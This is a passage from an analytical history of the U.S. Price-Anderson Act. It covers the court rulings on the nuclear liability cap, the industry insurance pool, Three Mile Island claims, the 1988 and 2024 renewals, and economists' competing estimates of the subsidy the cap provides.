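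Kendall had taken both early and late effects from the same study, so his table in McMillan's opinion looks very different. An average core melt, with the same chance of 1 in 20,000, would cause $400 million in property damage and 400 deaths from cancer over the following thirty years. McMillan noted that some courts were by then valuing a life at more than $1 million. At $1 million per death, the accident would cost about $800 million, well above the $560 million cap. If a hundred reactors ran for forty years, there would be about one chance in five of at least one such accident. Many of the families could never have proved that the reactor caused the cancer, so the claims that courts allowed might have stayed under the cap. The cap would then not have applied, but the victims would still have borne the rest of the loss.

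At the oral argument, Duke's lawyer, Steve Griffith, said that reactors worldwide had run for a combined 1,000 years without an accident that harmed the public. That record was too short to settle the dispute. Even if a core melt happened once every 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the study's rate, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 reactor-years would be about 60 percent. The Court acknowledged that the damage estimates were uncertain and cited the Environmental Protection Agency's critical review of the study. According to McMillan, the agency thought the study might have understated the risk by a factor of up to several hundred.

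The Court rejected McMillan's finding that the cap encouraged irresponsibility. It said that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that a utility would suffer heavily from an accident at its own plant. Duke did have a strong reason to prevent a core melt at McGuire, which cost about a billion dollars. But a utility also decides how much to spend on protections, such as a stronger containment building, that limit the harm to outsiders if a melt ruins the reactor. The prospect of losing the plant gives it little reason to spend more on these. Regulators can require them, so the Court's answer depends heavily on how well regulators do their job.

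The majority doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims anything in return for the claims it took away, but held that the Act was a fair substitute in any case. Victims got an assured fund, and the companies would waive their main legal defenses after a serious accident. Without the Act, the first people to win judgments might have exhausted the utility's assets before others could collect.

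Expert testimony supported this argument. Duke, one of the largest utilities in the country, could have raised only about $200 million for victims before it became insolvent. Private insurance would have added $140 million, and the Act offered $220 million more than that $340 million total. Solomon and Okrent (1977), in *Some comments on de facto limits on liability*, found the same problem in other industries, where a burst dam, a chemical plant accident or a plane crash into a full stadium could do far more damage than the responsible companies could pay for.

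Schultz answered that the victims could also have sued Westinghouse, which made the reactors and had billions of dollars in assets. They would have had to recover more than $220 million from Westinghouse to do better than under the Act. The Court doubted that a manufacturer could pay a judgment approaching $560 million, but it discussed only Duke's finances in detail. The victims might not have been able to prove that Westinghouse was responsible, but the Act made the question irrelevant. For a large enough accident, the lost claim against Westinghouse could have been worth more than everything the Act gave them.

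Like the Act's critics in the law reviews, McMillan thought the waiver was worth little. North Carolina's courts already held companies that blasted rock strictly liable. The Court replied that no court had decided whether the rule covered a nuclear accident, and that strict liability had exceptions for natural disasters and the acts of third parties. This seems fair, especially since the plaintiffs themselves had raised the danger of earthquakes and sabotage. The waiver was probably worth something, though less than the fund.

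The Act is harder to compare with workers' compensation, which the Court used as its model. An injured worker gives up the right to sue in return for moderate compensation that does not depend on how many other people were hurt. Under the Act, if total claims exceeded the cap, each victim's payment shrank as the number of victims grew. The Court dismissed this objection as another way of complaining that $560 million was too little.

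The Court also counted Congress's 1975 promise to act after a disaster as part of what the victims received. It pointed out that Congress had helped disaster victims before without having promised to, as when it authorized full compensation after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. The Court's other example was the 1947 explosion of ammonium nitrate fertilizer at Texas City, but Congress did not pass relief for those victims until 1955.

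McMillan had compared this sort of hope to that of Mr. Micawber, the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up. At the oral argument, a justice asked Griffith whether one Congress could bind the next. "No, sir, I don't think it can," he replied. He also admitted that a promise merely to consider the matter would not be a sufficient exchange by itself. By his account, Congress had refused to commit public money in advance to an almost inconceivable catastrophe and had deliberately left open who would pay for it.

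The plaintiffs had also argued that an accident would amount to the government taking their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The Court held that the Act did not stop victims from bringing such a claim against the United States, but it did not decide whether the claim would succeed. It therefore remained unclear whether victims of a disaster would have a right to money from the Treasury or would have to rely on Congress choosing to help them.

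### What the Court thought Congress had decided

*Duke Power* settled that Congress had the power to impose the cap, but not whether the public had accepted the risk. The majority asked whether a reasonable legislature could have adopted the law, and a law can pass that test even if few members of Congress read the damage estimates or attended the debate. The claim that people living near the plants accepted the risk through their representatives also requires a theory of consent, which the Court did not need to uphold the cap.

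The democratic argument for the Court's restraint is that if anyone can accept a risk for the whole country, it is more likely an elected Congress than a single judge in North Carolina. But the Court's deference does not show that Congress used this authority carefully. The neighbors also objected partly to the law's terms. Schultz told the justices that his clients opposed nuclear power, but he conceded that they would not object to the law if the government took responsibility for all the damage.

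A few months earlier, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), the Court had said more directly that Congress had chosen at least to try nuclear energy. *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (Metzger, 2005) recounts that the company applied in 1966 for a permit to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. Environmental groups later challenged how the Atomic Energy Commission had assessed the hazards of nuclear waste, and an appeals court found the commission's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed because the commission had followed at least the minimum procedures that the law required. It added that judges should not reopen Congress's choice while reviewing an agency's work.

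This is fairly good evidence that Congress had decided to permit the activity. An experiment carries some risk, and Congress had set up a licensing system to control that risk. But permitting the experiment does not determine who pays if it fails, and a decision to "try" something suggests that Congress might reconsider.

*Vermont Yankee* also weakens the Court's safety argument in *Duke Power*. Environmental Law Reporter's commentary on the earlier case, *Vermont Yankee*, suggested that the decision could be read as an instruction to federal courts to defer more to nuclear licensing. A few months later, the Court cited the same decision as proof that the licensing was thorough, and used it to dismiss McMillan's worry about careless operators. The neighbors thus had little chance to challenge the licensing process in court, and then lost their case over the cap partly because that process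 existed.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) complicates the idea that Congress had made one comprehensive decision about nuclear risk. Karen Silkwood worked at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. Plutonium contaminated her body and her apartment, and most of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died in a car accident before doctors could determine how much had reached her organs. Her father sued the company, and the jury awarded compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Quimbee's case summary.

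Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state jury could not award punitive damages against the company. The Court had recently confirmed that states could not regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but it held, by five votes to four, that this did not prevent such an award under state law. Congress had never shown that it intended to abolish state claims for radiation injuries, and federal law offered victims no remedy. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress had changed state law only for certain nuclear claims, which implied that it expected the rest of state law to remain in force, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* explains.

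The dissenters objected that punitive damages are meant to change how a company behaves, so a jury that awards them is in effect setting a safety standard. The same concern appears in a law review casenote, *Punitive Damage Award Against Nuclear Power Company Threatens Exclusivity of Federal Control*. The majority acknowledged the tension but thought Congress had been willing to accept it.

If the majority was right, Congress had not accepted on the public's behalf whatever risk remained after federal licensing. A state jury could still award punitive damages if it found a company's conduct bad enough. Congress limited these awards in 1988.

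## Three Mile Island and the move to an industry-funded pool

By the time the Supreme Court upheld the liability cap in 1978, Congress had already changed who would pay for damages up to that cap. The 1957 Act relied on a government promise of up to $500 million. In December 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with retrospective premiums, which every reactor owner would owe only after damages from an accident at any reactor exceeded the first layer of insurance.

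The nuclear insurance pools had proposed the idea. Congress passed a version in 1974, but President Ford vetoed it because one clause would have let Congress, without the president's signature, stop the law from taking effect. The next bill dropped that clause, and Ford's aide Jim Cannon recommended signing it. The White House file on the bill, Cannon (1975), *H.R. 8631*, includes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's explanation of what it wanted.

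### Why Congress replaced the federal indemnity

The committee said it had always wanted the nuclear industry to carry its own risks, but that the industry had been too young to do so. Only 54 reactors had operating licenses in 1975, too few to fund a large pool, so the committee chose to phase the indemnity out. Under Public Law 94-197 (1975), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could set the maximum retrospective premium between $2 million and $5 million per reactor for each accident. These limits again had little to do with the damage an accident might cause. The lower one was meant to end the indemnity by about 1985, and the upper one to protect smaller utilities, which might struggle to raise capital if they could owe more.

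The NRC set the premium at $5 million. In November 1982 it licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the pool to $400 million and in effect ended the federal indemnity for these reactors, according to a draft report to Congress written for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). After that, each new reactor raised the cap by $5 million.

| Date | Site's own insurance | Retrospective premiums | Federal indemnity | Cap |
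|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, before the change | $125 million | None | $435 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million from 80 reactors | None | $560 million |
| Early 1987 | $160 million | $540 million from 108 reactors | None | $700 million |

The committee saw no need to raise the cap faster or abolish it. It cited the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that a hundred reactors together had about a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident causing $150 million in damage. The study's director, Norman Rasmussen, had testified that the fund would cover any credible accident. The committee said that if he was wrong, Congress could vote more money, and the cap would mainly serve to make Congress reexamine the problem.

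The committee considered compulsory insurance and the retrospective premiums permanent, and said the Act was set to expire in 1987 to make Congress reassess the system. This is better evidence of deliberate risk acceptance than anything in the 1957 debate, because the committee expected later Congresses to look at the risk again.

### How a claim moves through the layers

After an accident, the money comes in this order:

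1. The insurers of the site pay first. They can advance living expenses and lost wages immediately, without admitting that anyone is liable.
2. If claims exceed the site's policy, or seem likely to, every owner of a large reactor pays an equal share of the excess for each reactor it owns, up to the maximum. The company that had the accident pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else.
3. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC must make sure the money arrives anyway. In 1975 the insurers thought they could cover up to $30 million of defaults. Beyond that, the government would pay and could then claim the defaulting owner's plant and revenues, or revoke its license.
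4. Once payments pass 15 percent of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the rest. The committee wanted medical bills, lost wages and property damage to come before pain and suffering. The operator's own property outside the plant would come after the losses of its neighbors.
5. If the damage exceeds the cap, the remaining victims depend on Congress.

If an accident in November 1982 had caused $360 million in damage, the site's insurers would have paid $160 million, and the owners of the 80 reactors would have paid the other $200 million, or $2.5 million per reactor. For $560 million in damage, the owners would have paid the maximum of $5 million per reactor. For $1 billion, they would have paid the same amount, and nobody would have been obliged to cover the remaining $440 million.

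Reitze and Rowe thought the deferred payments created only an "illusion of coverage," because the owners set nothing aside in advance. That seems too harsh, since the owners had valuable plants and the government guaranteed their payments. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* makes a stronger objection, that when an owner pays nothing until after a disaster, the cost of the risk does not appear in its yearly accounts the way an insurance premium would.

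The pool also weakened the link between an operator's carelessness and what it paid for an accident. For each dollar of damage between $160 million and $560 million, an operator with one reactor would have paid just over one cent for its own accident, and the other owners would have paid the rest. They had a financial reason to care how that operator ran its plant, but the law gave them no power to inspect it.

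### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of the fuel melted in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living near the plant to leave, but did not order an evacuation. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available and agreed to pay the living expenses of families who left.

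Insurance staff reached Harrisburg, the state capital, the next day and opened an office there on March 31. The details here come from *The Price-Anderson Act* (2005), a background paper by the American Nuclear Society, a professional society that favors nuclear power. The office paid out almost $12,000 on its first day. By April 2 the insurers had advanced money to 2,400 people, and on April 9, the busiest day, they paid $167,286. In all, 3,170 claimants received about $1.2 million for evacuation costs, an average of just under $400 each. Another 636 people received a total of about $92,000 for lost wages. Some families later returned money they had not needed.

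The lawsuits took much longer to resolve. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for the economic losses of people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant, and $5 million for a public health fund. By 1997 they had spent $42 million on settlements and $28 million on expenses, so about 40% of the money went to handling the claims.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the final total for Three Mile Island at about $71 million, including litigation costs. The Congressional Research Service (2018) gave a figure of $151 million, but the American Nuclear Society reports that amount as the insurance pools' total payments for all nuclear claims over 43 years, so the higher figure probably confuses the two totals.

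People who said that radiation had made them ill had a harder time getting their claims heard. In 1980 the NRC ruled that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," so the companies kept legal defenses they would otherwise have had to waive. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that, without that designation, these suits did not belong in federal court. Brown recounts that Congress reversed this decision in 1988 and applied the change to pending cases. The same appeals court upheld the change in 1991. The parties had spent much of the twelve years since the accident arguing over which courts should hear the claims.

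The claims of about 2,000 plaintiffs eventually came before one federal court. In 1996 Judge Sylvia Rambo ruled against all of them without a trial because they had too little admissible evidence that they had received harmful doses. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1999 for ten plaintiffs chosen as test cases but revived the claims of the others. None of those claims succeeded at trial, and the litigation ended in 2003. The American Nuclear Society says nobody substantiated any health damage from the accident. The court record is consistent with this claim, but it mainly shows how hard it is to prove what caused an illness years after a small release of radiation.

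The accident is good evidence that insurers can get modest sums to thousands of people within days. It did not test how the Act would handle a much larger loss, because the $71 million paid was only about half of the site's insurance and 13 percent of the cap. No other owner had to pay a retrospective premium, no judge had to divide an inadequate fund, and Congress did not have to keep its promise to act. The Act also does not cover the cost of cleaning up a ruined reactor. After the accident, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to afford the cleanup, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site.

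### Why the cap survived Chernobyl

Ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, Representative Ted Weiss of New York introduced a bill to abolish the liability cap. At a House hearing that July, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said he saw no need to change the Act. Weiss introduced similar bills in 1981 and 1983. Another bill, from Representative John Seiberling, would have removed the cap and imposed strict liability after any nuclear accident, however small. None of these bills passed.

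Congress was considering whether to renew the Act when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986. The cap was then about $700 million. Reitze and Rowe calculated that it had grown by 25 percent since 1957 while the cost of living had risen by 278 percent, which means the cap had lost about two-thirds of its real value.

By October 1986 leading members of both houses were close to agreeing on a cap of about $6.5 billion. Brown writes that the plant operators had strongly opposed a cap much above $2 billion until almost the end of the session. The House Rules Committee declined to send the bill to the floor, largely because members were threatening amendments that would take too long to debate. The Act's authority to cover new reactors therefore expired in August 1987.

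The lapse did not help the people who wanted to abolish the cap. If Congress had done nothing, the 108 reactors already running would have kept the old cap of about $700 million for the life of their licenses. Utilities had not ordered a new reactor in years, so there were hardly any future plants for the lapse to affect. Anyone who wanted more money for victims therefore had a strong reason to accept a higher cap rather than get no new law. This is probably a large part of why abolition failed, although the sponsors did not describe it that way.

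Opponents of nuclear power were also wary of losing the Act. Keiki Kehoe, testifying for the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups, said the public might benefit from a Price-Anderson Act if Congress revised it significantly. Without the Act, accident victims might have only the $160 million of private insurance if the utility went bankrupt. Most of the NRC's commissioners wanted to keep a cap on liability but raise it.

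The House Science Committee argued that "there is no such thing as unlimited compensation," because somebody must eventually decide how much money is available. The committee was discussing the Energy Department's contractors, whose liability the government still covered, and it did not want victims to have an open-ended claim on the Treasury. The point also applies to utilities, since abolishing the cap would not have given a bankrupt company more money. But it does not show that the industry pool needed a cap, because Congress could have limited what each owner paid in a year and kept collecting until every victim had been paid. Utilities would then have known the most they could owe in any year, although investors would not have known how long the payments would continue.

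Much of the later fight concerned the Energy Department contractors that ran government laboratories and weapons plants. Some members of Congress wanted the government to recover its payments from a contractor whose gross negligence had caused an accident. Several contractors warned that they might stop working for the department, and the energy secretary said he would recommend a veto of any bill with such a provision. Congress left the provision out and instead created civil and criminal penalties for safety violations.

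By then Congress had abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose recommendations most House members used to follow. Five committees examined the renewal, and the debate lasted from 1983 until President Reagan signed the law in August 1988. Far more members took part in this decision than in the one in 1957.

### The 1988 amendments

The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor for each accident and required the NRC to adjust it for inflation at least every five years. If claims and legal costs exceeded the fund, each owner could owe up to 5 percent more. The cap on liability rose to about $7.3 billion, roughly ten times the old one.

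An owner would pay at most $10 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the full amount would take seven years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that an annual limit protects the owners' finances but may delay payments to victims. The 1988 law lets the NRC ask Congress for money in the meantime, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress approves, and repay it with interest from later premiums. In that case, the government would be advancing the industry's payments, even though it no longer indemnified large reactors.

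The other changes dealt with problems that Three Mile Island had exposed. Congress created a federal "public liability action" for claims from any nuclear accident, so that a federal court could hear them together. The judge would still apply the tort law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law conflicted with the Act. Congress also removed the twenty-year limit on suits after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A victim who discovered an illness and its cause thirty years after the accident would have three years from the discovery to sue.

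The law now covered precautionary evacuations, including the extra costs to state and local governments, even if no accident followed. There had to be an imminent danger from radioactive material, and a state or local official with the authority to start the evacuation had to reasonably believe it was necessary. An official deciding whether to evacuate people would have less reason to worry about who would pay if the danger passed.

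Congress barred punitive damages only against defendants for whom the United States must make payments under an indemnity agreement. This protected taxpayers from paying for a contractor's punishment, but it did not clearly protect the utilities, most of which no longer had a federal indemnity. The Senate Energy Committee took no position on punitive damages against companies without an indemnity. The Senate Environment Committee thought the bar would also apply to a utility if the award pushed total damages above what the insurance and the pool covered. After *Silkwood*, a jury could therefore still award punitive damages against a careless reactor owner in at least some cases.

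In 1975, Congress had promised to act if losses exceeded the cap. The 1988 law made "full and prompt compensation" the aim and added a procedure. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims might exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggest where the money could come from, and propose at least one plan for paying every valid claim. The Senate must consider the plan under rules that limit debate. Congress also reserved the right to tax reactor owners to pay for the plan.

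The cap limits what a court can make the companies pay, but a later Congress could make them pay more. This is better for victims than the promise the Supreme Court considered in 1978, though Congress could still reject every plan. The law also left open whether taxpayers, electricity customers or shareholders would provide the money.

### Did the pool make operators police each other?

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. It sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant and grade its management, and it shares the results with the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' belief that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best ones.

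This kind of inspection could solve the problem Shavell identified, that an insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains its operators, because experienced staff from another nuclear plant can judge this much better. John Kemeny, who led the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, had concluded that people were the main safety problem, and INPO paid close attention to how people did their jobs.

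The retrospective premiums made every owner share the cost of an accident, but they gave each owner only a small financial stake in the safety of other owners' reactors. The Reactor Safety Study put the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for a hundred reactors, or 1 in 100,000 for each reactor. With a $5 million premium, the owner of one reactor therefore faced an expected loss of only $50 a year from any other reactor. Even if the study had understated the risk a hundredfold, the expected loss would be $5,000, which would hardly pay for an inspection. With 80 reactors in the pool, the owners' combined stake in each reactor would be $4,000 a year by the study's estimate, or $400,000 if the risk were a hundred times higher. A shared inspectorate makes more sense at the higher figure, but that figure assumes the official estimate was badly wrong.

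The timing also counts against this explanation. Congress created the premiums in 1975, but the owners founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident frightened them four years later. The other owners paid no retrospective premiums for that accident. When Congress made the premium much larger in 1988, INPO had already been inspecting plants for years.

Owners stood to lose far more if their reactors were shut down. The NRC kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed until 1985, and a utility that cannot run a billion-dollar reactor for six years loses much more than $5 million. Other owners could reasonably fear that another accident would turn the public and the regulator against every plant in the country, so they would have had good reason to watch each other even without the Price-Anderson Act.

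In Rees's account, the regulator also played a role. INPO had no power to close a plant and relied on persuasion, backed by the knowledge that the NRC could step in. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticized the management for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its leadership, and its top executives left.

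Mutual property insurance may also have contributed. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which provides the property cover that the NRC requires, belongs to the utilities it insures. A core melt is certain to wreck an expensive reactor but may do little damage outside the plant, so the owners have more reason to worry about shared property losses than about the liability pool.

Nobody can measure these effects separately, because the NRC tightened its rules just as the industry began inspecting itself. Still, the evidence suggests that regulation and the fear of closure mattered most, and that shared liability mattered little. The law also did not reward good operators with lower premiums. In 1975 Congress had allowed the NRC to charge less for a reactor that posed a smaller hazard because of its size or location. The 1988 amendments removed that power, so every reactor would owe the same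 amount after an accident at another plant, however safe it was.

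## The 2024 renewal and what the cap is worth

The Price-Anderson Act's authority to cover newly licensed reactors was due to expire at the end of 2025. In March 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, twice as long as the previous extension in 2005. Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Tom Carper had first put the extension in the ADVANCE Act, a bill to encourage new reactors. According to Exchange Monitor's *Minibus appropriations bill with Defense Department funds has Price-Anderson extension*, they then added it to a package of six spending bills that Congress was almost certain to pass. The ADVANCE Act became law in July, as part of *Public Law 118-67* (2024).

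Congress released the spending package on a Thursday (Picon, 2024, *Spending package would extend nuclear insurance backstop*), and President Biden signed it that Saturday. The Price-Anderson extension was on page 1007. In *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act*, the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear complains that the renewal passed "without a single hearing."

The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* notes, however, that both chambers had already included extensions of different lengths in their own nuclear bills. The House took up its bill in February under a procedure that limits debate to forty minutes and bars floor amendments, according to the Congressional Record. But in March, a member who objected to the forty-year extension could vote against it only by voting against the budget of the Defense Department and several other agencies. By contrast, five committees had worked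 on the 1988 renewal over several years.

The renewal's length matters as much as its haste, because the Joint Committee had relied on the expiry date to make Congress reassess the risk. Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but nothing will force it to before 2065. A reactor licensed that year would keep its protection for as long as it ran, probably into the next century.

### What the fund would pay today

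Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and the maximum retrospective premium is $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with the 5 percent surcharge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, of which 94 are operating. The other is San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California that still takes part. The cap for an accident at one reactor is therefore:

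95 × $165.9 million + $500 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for an accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, because the owners would owe the levy three times.

The annual limit on an owner's payments is now $24.7 million per reactor, so the pool can raise only about $2.3 billion a year and would take more than six years to pay in full. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, objects that payments spread over several years are worth less than their total suggests. At 5 percent interest, the $15 billion pool (without the surcharge) would be worth about $13 billion on the day of the accident. Earth Track also notes that the pool shrinks when reactors close.

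### Easier terms for small reactors

A plant made up of several small reactors, each producing 100 to 300 megawatts of electricity, counts as a single reactor for the levy if the whole plant produces no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of nearly $1 billion.

An arrangement close to the 1957 one still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts. The owner buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's size and the local population. The government pays for damage above that amount, and total liability cannot exceed $560 million. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, as it stood in July 2026, lets the NRC consider the cost of insurance and the size of the hazard when it sets the owner's share.

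NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. A single insurance policy of up to $74 million would cover all six. The Treasury could owe another $486 million, and victims would depend on Congress for anything beyond that. The plant would generate more than twice as much electricity as the reactor in WASH-740 and have the same $560 million cap, although consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since 1957.

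A lower cap might be reasonable for small reactors because they contain less radioactive material, but it is hard to see why six 77-megawatt reactors should have a cap of $560 million when six 120-megawatt reactors have one of more than $16 billion. By early 2025 the NRC was studying whether to require more coverage for the smaller reactors.

The Energy Department still indemnifies the contractors that run its reactors, and the cap on their liability is now $16.6 billion. The 2024 law also raised the limit for contractors' accidents outside the United States from $500 million to $2 billion, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

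### How economists value the cap

Economists usually value the cap by estimating the expected loss above it. Let *L* be the damage from an accident, *C* the cap, and *f(L)* the probability density of each amount of damage at one reactor in one year. The expected loss above the cap is

*S* = ∫ (*L* − *C*) *f(L)* d*L*, taken over all *L* greater than *C*.

The formula takes each possible accident that would cost more than the cap, multiplies the excess by the accident's probability, and adds up the results. But no American reactor has had such an accident, so nobody has data on that part of *f(L)*, which statisticians call the tail.

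Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to infer the tail from insurance premiums. An insurer that covers the first *A* dollars of damage pays for smaller accidents in full and pays *A* for every larger one. Its expected payment is therefore

∫ *L f(L)* d*L* for *L* up to *A*, plus *A* × the probability that *L* exceeds *A*.

If the premium reflects this payment, it gives one equation for the unknown curve. Owners in the mid-1980s paid an average of $400,000 a year for $160 million of cover, and Dubin and Rothwell took 70 percent of the premium, $280,000, as the expected payment. Their second equation came from a 1985 NRC estimate that each reactor had an 8-in-10-million chance a year of an accident costing $10 billion or more. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic distribution, a long-tailed curve defined by two parameters. The two equations determine these parameters, and the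 integral then gives the value of the cap.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the old $560 million cap and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

### Two corrections

In a comment published under the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million, but the insurers owed the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Part of the premium therefore paid for catastrophes, and the original estimates were four to ten times too high. In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the corrected figures at $13.3 million before 1988 and $2.3 million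 after.

Those figures were probably still far too high. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) found a mathematical error in both papers. The log-logistic curve describes the logarithm of the damage, and converting it into a density over dollars requires multiplying by *b/L*, where *b* is one of the two fitted numbers. Both papers omitted this factor, which gave large accidents far too much weight. With the factor restored, the same data gave $33,000 per reactor-year before 1988 and $3,000 after.

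A rough check supports Horst. The calculation assumed that no accident would cost more than $10 billion, so losses above the old cap could not exceed $9.44 billion. For the expected loss to reach $13.3 million a year, each reactor would need at least a 1-in-710 chance each year of an accident that exceeded the cap. At that rate, the hundred or so American reactors would have had such an accident about every seven years.

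Horst also distrusted the repaired model because it implied that each reactor had a 6.8 percent chance a year of doing more than $1 million of damage outside the plant, or about seven such accidents a year across the country. Horst changed the model to allow for the premiums that insurers refund after ten safe years, and set the chance of an accident at 0.057 percent. These changes raised the figure for the years before 1988 to $239,000 but left the later one at about $3,000.

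The $10 billion worst case counted property damage but not deaths or injuries. To test how much the worst case mattered, Horst replaced it with an arbitrary $500 billion and kept its probability the same. The estimate after 1988 rose from $3,000 to $3.2 million because $500 billion is far above a $7 billion cap, while $10 billion is barely above it.

The Canadian results vary just as widely. Canada then capped liability at C$75 million, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the cap's value to a reactor near Toronto at between C$670,000 and C$208 million a year, under ten assumptions about the worst accident. They adapted their method from Dubin and Rothwell's, and it may share the error that Horst found, so the range is more informative than any single estimate.

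### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 report on nuclear power, used accident probabilities and damages rather than premiums. It took the probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia and estimated injuries and property damage from an Energy Department study of a plant near Philadelphia. It assumed $5 million of liability for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. The result was about $600,000 per reactor-year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office thought that even if the true figure were ten times higher, paying for full insurance would raise that cost by only about 1 percent.

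The published numbers do not add up to the office's $600,000 figure, however. The office describes an accident that would cause $500 billion in damage and occur 3 times in 100 million years, which gives an expected loss of $15,000 a year. Other fatal accidents may account for the remaining $585,000, but the chapter does not list them. The office warned readers not to treat the $600,000 as a precise estimate.

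| Estimate, per reactor-year | Assumed worst case | Before 1988 | After 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, formula corrected | $10 billion | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | $10 billion | $239,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | $500 billion | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |
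| Congressional Budget Office | $500 billion | Not estimated | $600,000 |

The first three rows differ because of mistakes, which later authors could find and fix. Better mathematics cannot resolve the differences among the last three, which come from different beliefs about catastrophes.

### Why premiums reveal so little about the tail

The average single-reactor site paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for its $500 million policy. Suppose that, besides the smaller accidents the insurers expect, the reactor has a small chance of a catastrophe whose damage exceeds today's $16.3 billion cap.

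| Chance per year | Damage | Insurers' expected payment for the catastrophe | Expected loss above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $26.3 billion | $500 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $116.3 billion | $500 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $116.3 billion | $5,000 | $1 million |

The value of the cap grows tenfold from the first row to the second, but the insurers' expected payment stays the same. They owe $500 million either way, so they have no reason to find out which row is right. From the second row to the third, the value grows tenfold again and a fair premium rises by $4,500, which nobody could detect in a premium of $1.1 million.

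If the premium at least covers what the insurers expect to pay, the chance of using up the whole policy is at most about 1 in 450 a year. But for a $116.3 billion accident, that limit means the cap could be worth anywhere from zero to $220 million a year.

Anthony Heyes, who co-wrote the 1998 correction, made a more basic objection in the policy magazine Regulation (2002). The method assumes that the insurer knows the real odds and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought that no insurer knows them and called the situation "symmetric ignorance." He did not think his own number was closer to the truth than the one it had corrected, and guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That range is better read as an admission of ignorance than as another estimate. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, even half a cent would come to about $40 million a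 year, many times what he had published.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

The cap seems to subsidize reactor owners even if no accident ever exceeds it, because they save money every year by not having to insure against the worst accidents. Some defenders of the Act deny that it subsidizes anyone, since the Treasury has never paid for an accident above the cap. Heyes replied that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

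Rothwell, who had helped produce the highest estimates, later viewed the Act more favorably, concluding in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002) that there had been "no direct subsidy" of the industry. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pronuclear blog Atomic Insights, summarizes Rothwell's familiar argument that a bankrupt owner would often leave victims with less than the industry pool provides.

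Horst also points out that the formula compares the cap with a world in which somebody pays for all the damage, when in reality the owner would go bankrupt first. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage. If the owner has $10 billion in assets and a $500 million policy, victims could collect at most $10.5 billion under ordinary law, which is $5.8 billion less than under the Act. If the owner has $50 billion in assets and the same policy, they could collect $50.5 billion, which is $34.2 billion more than under the Act. The formula counts $83.7 billion above the cap in both cases. That is the harm the companies do not have to pay for, which the public needs to know, but it can greatly overstate what the owner gains.

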